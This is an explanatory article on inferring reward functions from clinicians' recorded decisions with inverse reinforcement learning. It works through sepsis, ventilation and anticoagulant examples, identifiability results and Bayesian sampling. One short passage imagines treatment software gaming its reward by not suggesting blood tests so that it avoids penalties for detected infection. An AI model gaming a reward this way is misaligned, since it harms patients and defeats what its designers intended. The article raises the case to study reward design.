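# Uncertainty about inferred reward functions in medical decision support

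## What does it mean to infer the goal of a treatment decision?

Clinical decision support software gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient when they have a decision to make. Much of it predicts outcomes, such as how likely a patient is to die or return to hospital. Some of it also recommends a treatment. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) describe this as a step from "what will happen" to "what should be done" in *Beyond Prediction*, a survey of the field. Recommending a treatment requires a standard for comparing treatments. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, that standard is a reward function, a rule that gives each combination of patient state and treatment a numerical score for how good it is. The reward function is the system's objective, and changing it can change the advice for the same patient.

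Designers of a medical decision support system can write its reward function themselves, or they can try to infer it from decisions clinicians have already made, assuming those decisions reveal what the clinicians were trying to achieve. Inference rarely gives a single answer, because different aims can lead to the same decisions. A careful method therefore returns a probability distribution over reward functions, and the quality of the system's advice depends partly on how it handles that uncertainty.

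### A course of treatment as a decision problem

Liu, Ngiam and Feng (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support*, interpret the standard formal model in clinical terms. The state is the patient's condition at one moment, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. An action is a treatment, such as a prescription or an operation. Transitions are the probabilities of the patient's next state, given the present state and the treatment, and Liu and colleagues think of them as representing the patient's own biology. The reward is a number given after each step, and it is higher when the patient improves.

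Researchers call this model a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state holds everything in the patient's history that matters for what comes next. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) points out that designers can satisfy this assumption by building a good summary of the history into the state. However, no summary can include information that nobody recorded.

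A policy is a rule for choosing a treatment in each patient state. Treatments can be compared by their Q-values. The Q-value of a treatment in a given state is the total future reward expected from giving it in that state and following a specified policy from then on. A heavy dose of sedative may make the next hour calmer but keep the patient on a ventilator for another day, and the Q-value includes both effects. Future rewards are usually discounted, meaning that a reward is multiplied by a factor slightly below 1 for each further step into the future.

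Riachi and colleagues describe an intensive-care system that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018 for treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Its actions were doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), with five levels of each, giving 25 possible combinations. The designers grouped patients' measurements into 750 states. The reward came only at the end, and was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after the onset of sepsis and −100 if the patient died. The discount factor was 0.99.

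Suppose that one dose leads, ten steps later, to survival with probability 0.8, and another dose to survival with probability 0.7. The first dose has a Q-value of 0.99^10 × (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100), or about 54, and the second has a Q-value of about 36. A policy that is best for this reward function picks the treatment with the highest Q-value in every state, so here it picks the first dose. The discount factor also reflects a judgement about how much later deaths matter. At 0.99, a death ten steps away counts about a tenth less than an immediate one, whereas at 0.9 it would count almost two thirds less.

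### Why a hand-written reward function is hard to get right

A reward of plus 100 if the patient survives and minus 100 if the patient dies is given only once, after a stay that may have involved dozens of dosing decisions, so it doesn't show which of them helped. Riachi and colleagues note that with such sparse rewards, the software needs more data to learn and estimates of a policy's value are noisier. A reward based only on survival also leaves out other things hospitals care about, such as length of stay and the cost of treatment.

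One remedy is to add rewards along the way, using measures that change from hour to hour. Raghu and colleagues tried this for sepsis in 2017 with a reward function that penalised high and rising SOFA scores, which measure how badly a patient's organs are failing. The resulting policy recommended less aggressive treatment for the patients with the most severe sepsis.

Raghu and colleagues attributed this to the small number of severe cases in the data. Gottesman and colleagues gave a more specific explanation in a 2018 critique, which Riachi and colleagues summarise. Clinicians had treated the sickest patients aggressively, and those patients had high SOFA scores, so aggressive treatment was associated with heavy penalties in the records. The records included no very sick patients who went untreated, so there was no comparison to correct this association. On this account, the problem came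 from the reward function and the data together, which is partly why a designer who checks only the reward function may see nothing wrong with it.

Software can also exploit short-term measures. Riachi and colleagues imagine software that decides which tests to order as well as which drugs to give. If evidence of a worsening infection brings a penalty, the software can avoid the penalty by not suggesting blood tests.

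Even when the measures are sensible, somebody must decide how much each one counts. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) faced this problem in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, which studied how clinicians take patients off ventilators. They used guidelines from the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania that set precise conditions for doing so, including a respiratory rate of at most 30, a heart rate of at most 130, and inspired oxygen of at most 50%. They found that the order of priority among these conditions depended mostly on each clinician's experience and that nobody had written it down.

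Cheng and colleagues met a similar difficulty in a system for ordering laboratory tests, which Riachi and colleagues also review. They chose the four components of its reward by hand: organ failure, whether a test led to treatment, how informative the result was, and cost. They then adjusted the priorities among these until the new policy ordered about as many tests as clinicians had, so the trade-off was based on past decisions.

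### Working backwards from recorded decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a general method for finding a reward function that would explain observed decisions. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists as one advantage of IRL that demonstrations can replace a specification written by hand, since recordings of people doing a task are often easier to get than a full account of what they want. In medicine, the treatment decisions that hospitals already record can serve as demonstrations.

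Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They recognised that many reward functions could make the same behaviour optimal, and used a rule of thumb to pick the one that best separates the observed policy from other policies. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead assigned a probability to every candidate. Clinical applications came slowly. When Yu and colleagues applied the Bayesian method to ventilation and sedation in 2019, they called earlier clinical work with IRL "quite limited". *State of the Art of Machine Learning–Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a 2022 review of intensive-care research, included six papers on treatment decisions, two of which used IRL.

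Four of those six papers used the same source, MIMIC-III, a database open to researchers anywhere once they sign an agreement. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes data on 38,597 adult patients and 53,423 intensive-care stays between 2001 and 2012, all at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. An average admission has 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements, and the database also records the medications given. Researchers can therefore reconstruct much of what the staff could see and what they did next, but the staff's reasons appear only in free-text notes, if at all. A reward function inferred from MIMIC-III describes, at best, how one hospital practised in those years. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, is larger, with about 94,458 intensive-care stays according to *M3*, a 2026 paper on searching such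 data with language models, but its patients come from the same hospital.

Bayesian IRL, the form that returns a probability distribution over reward functions, starts with a prior, the probability assigned to each reward function before looking at the decisions. The prior can be flat, with every candidate equally probable, or it can include medical knowledge, such as that no reasonable reward function puts a positive value on bleeding. The likelihood of each candidate is how probable the recorded decisions would be if the clinicians had been pursuing it. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the posterior, the probability distribution over reward functions after accounting for the observed decisions.

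The likelihood needs a link between what clinicians want and what they do. This link is the choice model. Ramachandran and Amir used a form that physicists know as the Boltzmann distribution:

P(treatment *a* in state *s*) = exp(β × Q(*s*, *a*)) / (sum of exp(β × Q(*s*, *b*)) over every available treatment *b*)

Here Q is the Q-value under the candidate reward function, assuming that later treatments follow the best policy for that candidate. Better treatments are more probable, and the rationality parameter β (Ramachandran and Amir write it as α) sets how much more. At β = 0 the clinician picks at random, and as β grows, the clinician picks the best treatment almost every time. Under the Boltzmann model, a single odd decision counts against a reward function but doesn't rule it out, as it would if the model required perfect choices.

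Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the decision-maker pursues one reward function and follows one policy throughout, so the probability of a whole record is the product of the probabilities of the separate decisions. This assumption is convenient, but it is a strong one to make about a hospital's staff over more than a decade.

### Not knowing the aim and not knowing the effect

Doctors are often unsure what a treatment will do. This is easily confused with uncertainty about the reward function, which is different. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, separates the two by treating the choice of treatment as an expected utility problem. For each treatment, one multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by that outcome's worth to the patient, then adds the results.

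Weisenthal uses the example of statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs. A good trial can help estimate how likely a given patient is to have a stroke or muscle damage, with and without the drug. A trial ten times as large would make those probabilities more precise, but it would not show how much muscle pain this patient would accept to avoid a stroke, because patients value these outcomes differently. Guidelines can hide this distinction between probabilities and preferences. As Weisenthal points out, a rule that recommends statins to everyone whose cardiovascular risk exceeds 10% applies one cutoff to people with different preferences.

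Recorded decisions are evidence of how much clinicians value different outcomes, but only given some assumption about how likely those outcomes are. A clinician who withholds a drug may think its side effect is terrible or may think it is likely, and the recorded decision is the same either way. Ramachandran and Amir avoid the problem by taking the transition probabilities as known. That is optimistic for intensive care, since Yu and colleagues say that accurate models of how patients respond are rarely available in clinical settings. A mistake about what a drug does can therefore lead to a mistake about what clinicians want.

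### Describing, imitating, improving

Researchers use inferred reward functions for different purposes, which have different requirements. One purpose is to describe past care. Yu and colleagues inferred seven weights from the Boston records, scaled to add up to 1. The largest were 0.28, on the penalty for each further hour on the ventilator, and 0.26, on keeping vital signs in a normal range; equal weights would each have been about 0.14. They concluded that doctors gave these two considerations priority. Riachi and colleagues suggest comparing clinicians in the same way. A clinician who treats early may put more value on prevention, and one who orders many tests may be more averse to risk. For this purpose the reward function is itself the finding, so it matters a great deal whether other weights would have explained the decisions equally well.

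Errors in the inferred reward function matter less when the goal is to imitate clinicians, because a wrong function does no harm if it produces the right behaviour. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that their algorithm performs close to the expert, as judged by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. Software can also copy decisions directly, without inferring a reward function. The usual reason for inferring one, which Arora and Doshi give, is that a copied policy can become useless after a slight change in circumstances, while a reward function can be used to generate a new policy that suits them. But the reward function then has to work in situations that the records do not cover, so its errors matter more again.

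Another hope is that inferred rewards can be used to recommend better care than doctors gave in the past. Yu and colleagues claim that their weights can be used to suggest new and effective treatment protocols. However, they mainly tested whether the learned policy agreed with the doctors, whose combined ventilator and sedation decisions it matched 53.9% of the time. Agreement with current practice cannot show an improvement on it. Riachi and colleagues argue that treating records as demonstrations of the best possible care undermines the aim of finding better care. Learning only from the patients who did well is an alternative, but they warn that this would tend to remove the severe cases, for whom advice may matter most.

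The Boltzmann model allows for clinicians who had the right aims but sometimes chose badly, because they were tired or the case was confusing. Software that pursued the same aims more consistently could then do better than they did. In a cautious version of this view, Riachi and colleagues expect the reward function behind an improved policy to be close to the one behind current practice, which would make IRL a useful starting point for designing rewards.

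The argument fails if the clinicians had the wrong aims. Weisenthal imagines a medical community that prescribes statins based on cholesterol level alone, without considering heart attacks or strokes. A reward function inferred from its records would probably be about cholesterol, and pursuing it more consistently would repeat the community's mistake more reliably. A hospital's records cannot show whether its clinicians had the right aims, because they only reflect what the clinicians pursued.

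### A worked example: whether to give an anticoagulant

Suppose that a doctor must decide whether to give a patient an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots and makes bleeding more likely. The numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and come from no trial. The worth of each option is:

value of treating = benefit − *w* × bleeding risk

value of not treating = 0

The benefit can be read as the drop in the patient's chance of a serious clot, and the bleeding risk as the added chance of a serious bleed. The weight *w* is then how many serious clots are as bad as one serious bleed. Nothing follows this single decision, so the Q-value of treating is the value above, without discounting.

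The past patients in the records all had a benefit of 0.30 and a bleeding risk of 0.02. The new patient has the same benefit but a bleeding risk of 0.10. The system has these figures but not the value of *w*, for which the candidates are 1, 2 and 8. With *w* = 1, a bleed is as bad as a clot, and with *w* = 8 it is eight times as bad. The example therefore includes uncertainty about the objective but none about what the drug does.

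With only two options, one of them worth 0, the Boltzmann formula becomes short. The probability of treating is exp(β × value) divided by exp(β × value) + 1, where "value" means the value of treating. Dividing top and bottom by exp(β × value) gives the choice model:

P(treat) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × value))

If treating is worth 0.5, a doctor with β = 2 treats about 73% of the time and a doctor with β = 10 about 99% of the time. If treating is worth only 0.05, even the more reliable doctor, with β = 10, treats just 62% of the time. The system has to use decisions about patients with a bleeding risk of 0.02, and this assumption about how doctors choose, to advise on someone whose risk is five times as high.

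## Why do the same decisions fit many different goals?

Suppose doctors gave the anticoagulant to 94.3% of the past patients, and the records are so extensive that this figure has no sampling error. The system still can't work out the weight *w* on bleeding, because several values of *w* predict exactly 94.3%. More records of the same kind would not help. Researchers call a reward function identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Reward functions inferred from decisions are rarely identifiable, and the practical issue is whether the remaining candidates lead to the same advice.

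Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test for whether this ambiguity matters. They group together all the reward functions that would produce identical data. The ambiguity is harmless for a particular purpose if every reward function in the group leads to the same result for that purpose. Reward functions that lead to the same result for last year's patients can still lead to different results for next year's.

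### Constants, scale and shaping

The most extreme ambiguity comes from a reward function that gives zero to everything. Every treatment is then optimal, so the function explains any set of records, as Arora and Doshi note. The Boltzmann choice model rules this function out. If treating and not treating have the same value, the model predicts that doctors treat half their patients, but these doctors treated 94.3%.

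Adding the same constant to every reward is harmless only if treatment cannot change how long the patient receives it. If treatment continues indefinitely with a discount factor of 0.99, an extra 1 at each step adds 100 to every Q-value and changes no decision. But hospital stays end, and treatment can affect when they do. An extra 1 for each hour in intensive care would favour longer stays, and a penalty of 1 for each hour would favour anything that shortened them, including death.

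Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which treatment is best. For example, rewarding survival with 1 instead of 100, and death with −1 instead of −100, divides every Q-value by 100 but keeps the treatments in the same order. Scale matters when someone adds a penalty in different units or averages several inferred reward functions, because a function on a larger scale then counts for more.

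The least obvious of these changes is potential-based shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each patient state, and add a term to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′*:

R′(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor. Over a course of treatment that passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the extra terms add up to

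[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + … = −Φ(*s*₀)

Everything cancels except the term for the starting state, so the new Q-value of each treatment is Q(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*). Since Φ(*s*) is the same for every treatment in that state, their ranking doesn't change. The Boltzmann probabilities don't change either, because the factor exp(−βΦ(*s*)) appears in both the numerator and denominator.

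Riachi and colleagues suggest building Φ from an estimate of the patient's risk of death. Suppose Φ is −100 times that risk, the discount factor is 0.99, and a patient's risk is 40%. The extra reward is 0.99 × (−30) + 40 = 10.3 if the risk falls to 30%, and −9.5 if it rises to 50%. Over the whole course, the discounted total of these rewards is 40 whatever happens in between, provided that Φ is zero once the course has ended. The extra rewards therefore don't change which decisions are best. That is no longer guaranteed if a designer sets Φ to −100 at death, which seems natural because the risk is then 100%.

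Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that rescaling and shaping a reward function preserve the best policy, and that any other change may not, unless one assumes more about the decision problem. Designers can therefore use shaping to add hourly rewards without changing which policy is best. The same result makes it hard to infer clinicians' goals from records. One analyst could report that clinicians care about every hourly change in risk, and another that they care only about survival, and nobody could tell from the clinicians' decisions which analyst was right.

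Shaping is harmless if only the advice matters, and it stays harmless when patients start to respond differently to treatment, as long as the extra term depends on the state the patient actually reaches. But many systems store a single reward for each state and treatment, averaged over possible next states using the transition probabilities at the time. When a new drug changes how patients respond, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and the recommendation can change for no medical reason.

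### The weight on bleeding and the reliability of doctors

In the anticoagulant example, treating a past patient is worth 0.30 − 0.02*w*. The choice model multiplies this by β, and nothing else about the doctor enters the prediction. Consider two explanations of the records:

- With *w* = 1 and β = 10, the product is 10 × 0.28 = 2.8.
- With *w* = 8 and β = 20, the product is 20 × 0.14 = 2.8.

Both accounts predict that doctors treat 1 / (1 + exp(−2.8)), or 94.3%, of these patients. In the first, doctors worry little about bleeding and are moderately reliable. In the second, they worry a lot about bleeding and so see less advantage in treating, but they are reliable enough to treat just as often. Data from a million more patients of this kind would make the estimate of 2.8 more precise but would not separate the doctors' reliability from their worry about bleeding.

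Other weights also fit the records, such as *w* = 2 with a β of about 10.8 and *w* = 14 with a β of 140. Only weights of 15 or more are incompatible with the records, because treating would then be no better than not treating and doctors would treat at most half of their patients. For the new patient, whose bleeding risk is 0.10, treating is worth 0.30 − 0.10*w*. It is therefore the better choice only if *w* is below 3, a threshold well inside the range that fits the records. For example, treating is worth 0.20 with *w* = 1 and −0.50 with *w* = 8.

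Rescaling a reward function is harmless, but this ambiguity is dangerous because the two reward functions differ only in scale for the patients in the records, while for the new patient they differ in more than scale. For the past patients, moving from *w* = 1 to *w* = 8 halves the value of treating, from 0.28 to 0.14. For them, this is indistinguishable from halving the whole reward function, and doubling β compensates for it. For the new patient, the same change makes treatment harmful instead of beneficial.

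Doctors' mistakes provide information about their goals. If doctors were perfect, they would treat every past patient for any *w* below 15, so the records would show only that *w* is in that range. If they make errors as a Boltzmann model with a known β predicts, the frequency of errors shows how close the decision was. For example, with β = 10, a treatment rate of 94.3% implies *w* = 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that unlimited decisions from a perfect decision-maker can't distinguish between reward functions with the same best treatments, whereas unlimited Boltzmann decisions with a known β leave a much smaller group, which excludes rescaled copies.

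That precision comes from assuming β. Had the analyst assumed 20, the same records would have implied *w* = 8 with equal confidence.

This ambiguity matters little for patients like those in the records. Under the Boltzmann model with a positive β, the treatment that doctors choose most often in a state is the best one for that state, so the system can find it by counting. But the reward function was inferred to advise on different patients and treatments, and the ambiguity affects that advice.

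### When risks change or the records have gaps

The example also assumes that bleeding is doctors' only reason not to treat. Suppose instead that they give bleeding no weight and subtract 0.16 for every treated patient to account for blood tests and inconvenience. Treating a past patient is then worth 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, the same as with *w* = 8. Now suppose these patients' bleeding risk rises to 0.10, perhaps because they begin taking another drug. Treating them is worth −0.50 with *w* = 8, but still 0.14 if doctors count only the tests and inconvenience.

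Skalse and colleagues call this kind of swap *S′*-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible next states while keeping the average the same. They prove that for any true reward function and any new set of transition probabilities, some reward function fits the old decisions perfectly but has any chosen average reward under the new probabilities wherever they differ from the old ones, so the records place no limit on the average reward there.

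The theorem shows that such reward functions exist, but not that a sensible method would choose one. It also depends on letting the reward vary with the patient's next state. A designer can forbid this by allowing only one number for each state and treatment, but that mostly hides the difficulty, because if a single number covers both bleeding and inconvenience, the system has no separate value for bleeding to update when the risk changes.

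When a state never occurs in the records, there are no decisions about it to explain, so its reward comes from the prior or from the formula the designer chose for extending the reward function to new cases. Arora and Doshi warn that two reward functions that differ for only a few combinations of state and treatment can produce considerably different policies. A good fit to common cases is therefore weak evidence that a reward function is right for rare ones.

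A treatment that never appears in the data is harder to interpret. Under the Boltzmann model, every available treatment has some chance of being chosen, so a drug's absence from thousands of decisions counts as strong evidence that doctors thought it a poor choice. That may be true, but the hospital may also not have stocked the drug, or a protocol may have forbidden it. If the drug was unavailable and the analyst still lists it as an option, the inference wrongly attributes its absence to the doctors' values.

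The Q-values of treatments missing from the records are unreliable too. Riachi and colleagues describe work by Fujimoto and colleagues on software that learns only from stored records. The software overestimated the returns from combinations of state and treatment absent from its records, even when the records came from an optimal policy. Since the choice model compares Q-values, an inflated Q-value for a missing treatment also distorts the explanation of the treatments doctors did give.

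### What a second setting can reveal

Doctors' decisions reveal more about their aims when their circumstances vary. If the anticoagulant records had included patients with a bleeding risk of 0.10, doctors with *w* = 1 and β = 10 would have treated 88% of them, and doctors with *w* = 8 and β = 20 would have treated almost none. A handful of such patients would separate the two explanations, but only if β is the same for both groups of patients. If doctors are less reliable with harder cases, the second group adds a second unknown β as well as a second treatment rate.

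Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, examine how far this idea applies to courses of treatment with many steps. They study a decision-maker who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping choices varied, where λ sets the size of the bonus and plays the role of 1/β. The decision-maker's choice probabilities have the Boltzmann form, with Q-values that include future bonuses.

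With one setting, their answer is discouraging. Let π(*a*|*s*) be the probability of choosing treatment *a* in state *s*. Pick any number *v*(*s*) for each state, and the reward function

*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ × (expected *v* of the next state)

reproduces the observed policy exactly, with *v*(*s*) as the total future value of being in state *s*. So the decisions reveal nothing about how good it is to be in one state rather than another. Setting *v* to zero everywhere gives a reward that merely restates how common each treatment was, as if clinicians wanted nothing except to do what they usually do.

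The sepsis system of Komorowski and colleagues had 750 states and 25 treatments, so its reward function could have 18,750 separate values, one for each pair of state and treatment. The probabilities of choosing each treatment in a given state must add up to 1, so even a perfectly known policy provides only 24 independent numbers per state, or 18,000 in all. That leaves 750 degrees of freedom in the rewards, one for each state.

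Observing decisions in a second setting can help identify the reward function. Cao and colleagues prove that if two decision-makers have the same reward function but different discount factors, or face sufficiently different transition probabilities, then their two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. The condition for "sufficiently different" is technical, but *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains plainly when it fails. The two settings cannot identify the original reward if shaping it with one potential in the first setting and another in the second produces the same shaped reward function.

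The theorem could apply to two hospitals, or to one hospital before and after a new drug arrived, but only if the clinicians in both settings want the same things, λ is known, and both policies and both sets of transition probabilities are known exactly. Clinicians at two hospitals may well have different aims, in which case either no reward function would fit both hospitals, or the one that did would describe neither group's aims. Cao and colleagues also warn that, because the reward is recovered by solving a system of linear equations, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward when the two settings are nearly alike.

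A further result applies to a single setting in which treatment lasts a fixed number of steps. A doctor with one decision left has less reason to think about the future than a doctor with ten left, so comparing their decisions can serve the same purpose as a second discount factor. For this to identify the reward, the reward for each state and treatment must stay the same over time, the analyst must know the reward at the end, and the treatments must have sufficiently varied effects. This approach could suit a drug course of fixed length, but it is harder to see how to use it in intensive care, where the length of stay isn't fixed in advance.

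### Unknown aims and unknown mistakes

All these results assume that the analyst knows how clinicians turn aims into decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any process, sensible or not, that turns the reward function into a policy. In their first theorem, they prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is short because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy.

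The anticoagulant model gives a small example of this. If the doctors' aims are reversed, so that treating a past patient with *w* = 1 is worth −0.28, and β is set to −10, the product is again 2.8 and the model again predicts 94.3%. The doctors would then be trying to harm their patients and consistently failing. This explanation is implausible, but no treatment rate can rule it out, so the analyst does so by requiring β to be positive.

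Preferring simple explanations does not rule out such absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, reversing both adds almost nothing to that length, so the malicious but incompetent doctor is about as simple an explanation as the well-meaning one. A doctor who has no aims and follows a fixed habit is among the simplest explanations. They also conjecture that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex than these, because it has to describe real human biases in detail.

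This problem is worse than the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues resolve, because more data from more settings doesn't necessarily help. An assumption about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as a mistake, does help. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and stress that observation alone can't supply them. They don't claim that inference is hopeless once someone has made these assumptions. They point out that people judge each other's aims all the time and often agree, so people must share many normative assumptions.

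The assumption that doctors don't want to harm patients is easy to accept. I would expect disagreement in less dramatic cases. For example, a doctor might stop prescribing anticoagulants for a month after one of her patients bleeds badly. Two different explanations would produce the same prescriptions. She may have come to think bleeding is worse than she had believed, in which case *w* has risen and a system that shares her aims should become more cautious. Or the memory may be distorting her judgement, in which case *w* is unchanged and the system should keep recommending the drug.

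### Seven weights for ventilation and sedation

The study of ventilation and sedation by Yu and colleagues shows how these ambiguities affect a clinical finding. They started with 8,860 adult admissions involving invasive ventilation and kept the 707 in which the patient received the sedative propofol, spent at least 24 hours on the ventilator and was successfully discharged. They used 566 of these for training and 141 for testing. The decision at each ten-minute interval was one of eight options, combining ventilator on or off with one of four sedation levels.

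They first tried Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which failed to converge, then used Bayesian IRL with a flat prior. The table lists all seven weights they inferred, the equal weights they used for comparison, and a third set calculated here from their formula.

| Component of the reward | Inferred | Equal | Same best policy as inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs within range | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
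| Sharp changes in vital signs (penalty) | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Coming off the ventilator | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Staying off the ventilator | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Being off it when oxygen conditions are not met (penalty) | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Each further hour on the ventilator | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Going back on the ventilator (penalty) | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

The inferred weights matched the doctors' combined decisions 53.9% of the time, only slightly more than the 53.5% for equal weights. For the ventilator alone, the figures were 99.7% and 99.6%, and for sedation, 54.2% and 53.9%. Yu and colleagues call it surprising that such different weights performed so similarly.

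The match rates give little support to the conclusion that doctors put stable vital signs and time on the ventilator first. The test set had about 150,100 steps, so if the percentages are shares of those steps, the inferred weights' advantage of 0.4 points is about 600 steps, or roughly half of an average test admission of about 1,065 steps. The records are evidence against some weightings, since three randomly generated sets of weights matched only 14.1% to 23.5% of decisions, but they barely distinguish the inferred weights from no priorities at all.

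Shaping makes this difficulty worse. Suppose Φ is 0.5 when the patient is off the ventilator and 0 when the patient is on it, with a discount factor of 0.99. This adds 0.495 to the reward for coming off and 0.5 to the penalty for going back on, and takes 0.005 from the reward for staying off. Dividing all seven weights by their new total, 1.99, gives the last column of the table. If the model has no fixed end point, the best policy is unchanged and matches the doctors' decisions as well as before. But going back on the ventilator is now the second most important concern instead of the least important, and the weight on a further hour on it has fallen by about half.

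The sizes of the weights are also hard to compare. The weight on vital signs multiplies a sum over three measurements, each contributing roughly 0.5 when far out of range and 1.5 when well inside it, while the weight on ventilator time multiplies either 0 or 1. Yu and colleagues describe ventilator time as a penalty, but their printed formula adds it to the reward. This may be only a misprint, but if the software used the formula as printed, the largest of the seven weights rewarded keeping patients on the ventilator.

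Excluding patients who were not successfully discharged leaves a gap that no choice of weights can repair. Yu and colleagues excluded them because many deaths have causes unrelated to ventilation or sedation, which is reasonable for isolating the effects of those two treatments. But clinicians didn't know in advance who would survive. If they kept some patients on the ventilator for fear that they would die, and the data contain no deaths, the inference has to attribute that caution to something else, such as a concern for steady vital signs.

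Yu and colleagues report the single set of seven weights that their procedure produced, without a measure of spread. Bayesian IRL could have shown how much each weight can change without making the doctors' decisions much less probable.

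## How is a probability distribution over reward functions computed?

Bayesian IRL gives every candidate reward function R a probability by Bayes' rule:

P(R | decisions) = P(R) × P(decisions | R) / (sum of the same product over every candidate)

P(R) is the prior and P(decisions | R) is the likelihood. Under the Boltzmann choice model, the likelihood has one factor for each recorded decision:

P(decisions | R) = product over all records (*s*, *a*) of exp(β × Q(*s*, *a*)) / (sum of exp(β × Q(*s*, *b*)) over every available treatment *b*)

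With three candidate reward functions and a single decision, the calculation takes a few lines. Realistic problems have far too many candidates to list, and finding the Q-values for even one requires solving a decision problem. Methods for computing the posterior differ mainly in how they avoid this work, and some of their shortcuts change the resulting distribution.

### Ten patients and three weights

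Suppose the anticoagulant records cover ten past patients and that doctors treated nine of them. Suppose also that β is 10 and that each of the three candidate weights on bleeding has a prior probability of one third.

| Weight *w* | Value of treating | Probability of treating | Likelihood of 9 treated, 1 not | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.943 | 0.0337 | 0.347 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.931 | 0.0363 | 0.373 |
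| 8 | 0.14 | 0.802 | 0.0272 | 0.280 |

The likelihood of each reward function is the probability of treating, raised to the ninth power, times the probability of not treating. Because the priors are equal, each reward function's posterior probability is its likelihood divided by the sum of the three likelihoods, 0.0972.

After ten decisions, each probability is still close to one third, because the evidence nearly cancels. The nine decisions to treat raise the odds of *w* = 1 over *w* = 8 by a factor of about 4.3, but the one decision not to treat lowers them by a factor of about 3.5. For the new patient, whose bleeding risk is 0.10, treatment does more harm than good only if *w* is 8, which still has a probability of 28%.

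Data on more patients would reduce the uncertainty, as long as β really is 10. If doctors had treated 90 patients out of 100, the posterior probabilities would be 0.31, 0.65 and 0.04.

The denominator of the choice model differs for each reward function, so it doesn't cancel when one compares two of them, though it is easy to leave out of this calculation. Ramachandran and Amir write the likelihood as exp(β × the sum of the Q-values of the chosen treatments), divided by a constant that does cancel. Without the choice model's denominator, *w* = 1 would have a probability of 0.858 given the ten patients, and *w* = 8 a probability of about three in a million. The untreated patient would have no effect on the result, because not treating has a value of 0, and the formula would favour whichever weight gave treatment the highest value.

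### Sampling reward functions

The sepsis system of Komorowski and colleagues had 750 patient states. If the reward in each state could take only ten values, there would be 10^750 reward functions to compare. Ramachandran and Amir therefore draw a sample of reward functions in which each one appears about as often as its posterior probability warrants. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that explore a distribution by taking small random steps:

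1. Pick a random reward function from a grid of possible values, and solve for its best policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function on the grid.
3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the proposed rewards. If some treatment now has a higher Q-value than the one the policy picks, improve the policy until none does.
4. Divide the posterior probability of the proposed reward function by that of the current one. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to the proposal. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio, and stay put if the move fails.
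5. Record the current reward function and return to step 2.

In the example with three weights, a sampler at *w* = 2 that proposes *w* = 8 moves with probability 0.280 / 0.373, or 0.75. A sampler at *w* = 8 that proposes *w* = 2 always moves. If both proposals are equally common, moves in the two directions are equally frequent when the sampler spends 37.3% of its time at *w* = 2 and 28.0% at *w* = 8, since 0.373 × 0.75 = 0.280 × 1. The calculation uses only ratios, so it doesn't require the sum over all candidates in Bayes' rule.

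The third step takes the most computation. In the anticoagulant example, the Q-value is a one-line formula, but in a course of treatment it depends on the rewards of every state the patient might reach later. Changing the reward of one state can therefore change the Q-values in every state. With 750 states, evaluating a single policy means solving 750 equations in 750 unknowns, and finding the best policy can require evaluating several.

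PolicyWalk avoids some of the work. While the policy stays the same, its Q-values are a linear function of the rewards, so updating them takes little computation. When the best policy changes, it usually changes only slightly, so the old one is a good starting point. The sampler still has to check every proposal, though, and it needs a great many samples because it moves in small steps, which makes successive samples nearly identical.

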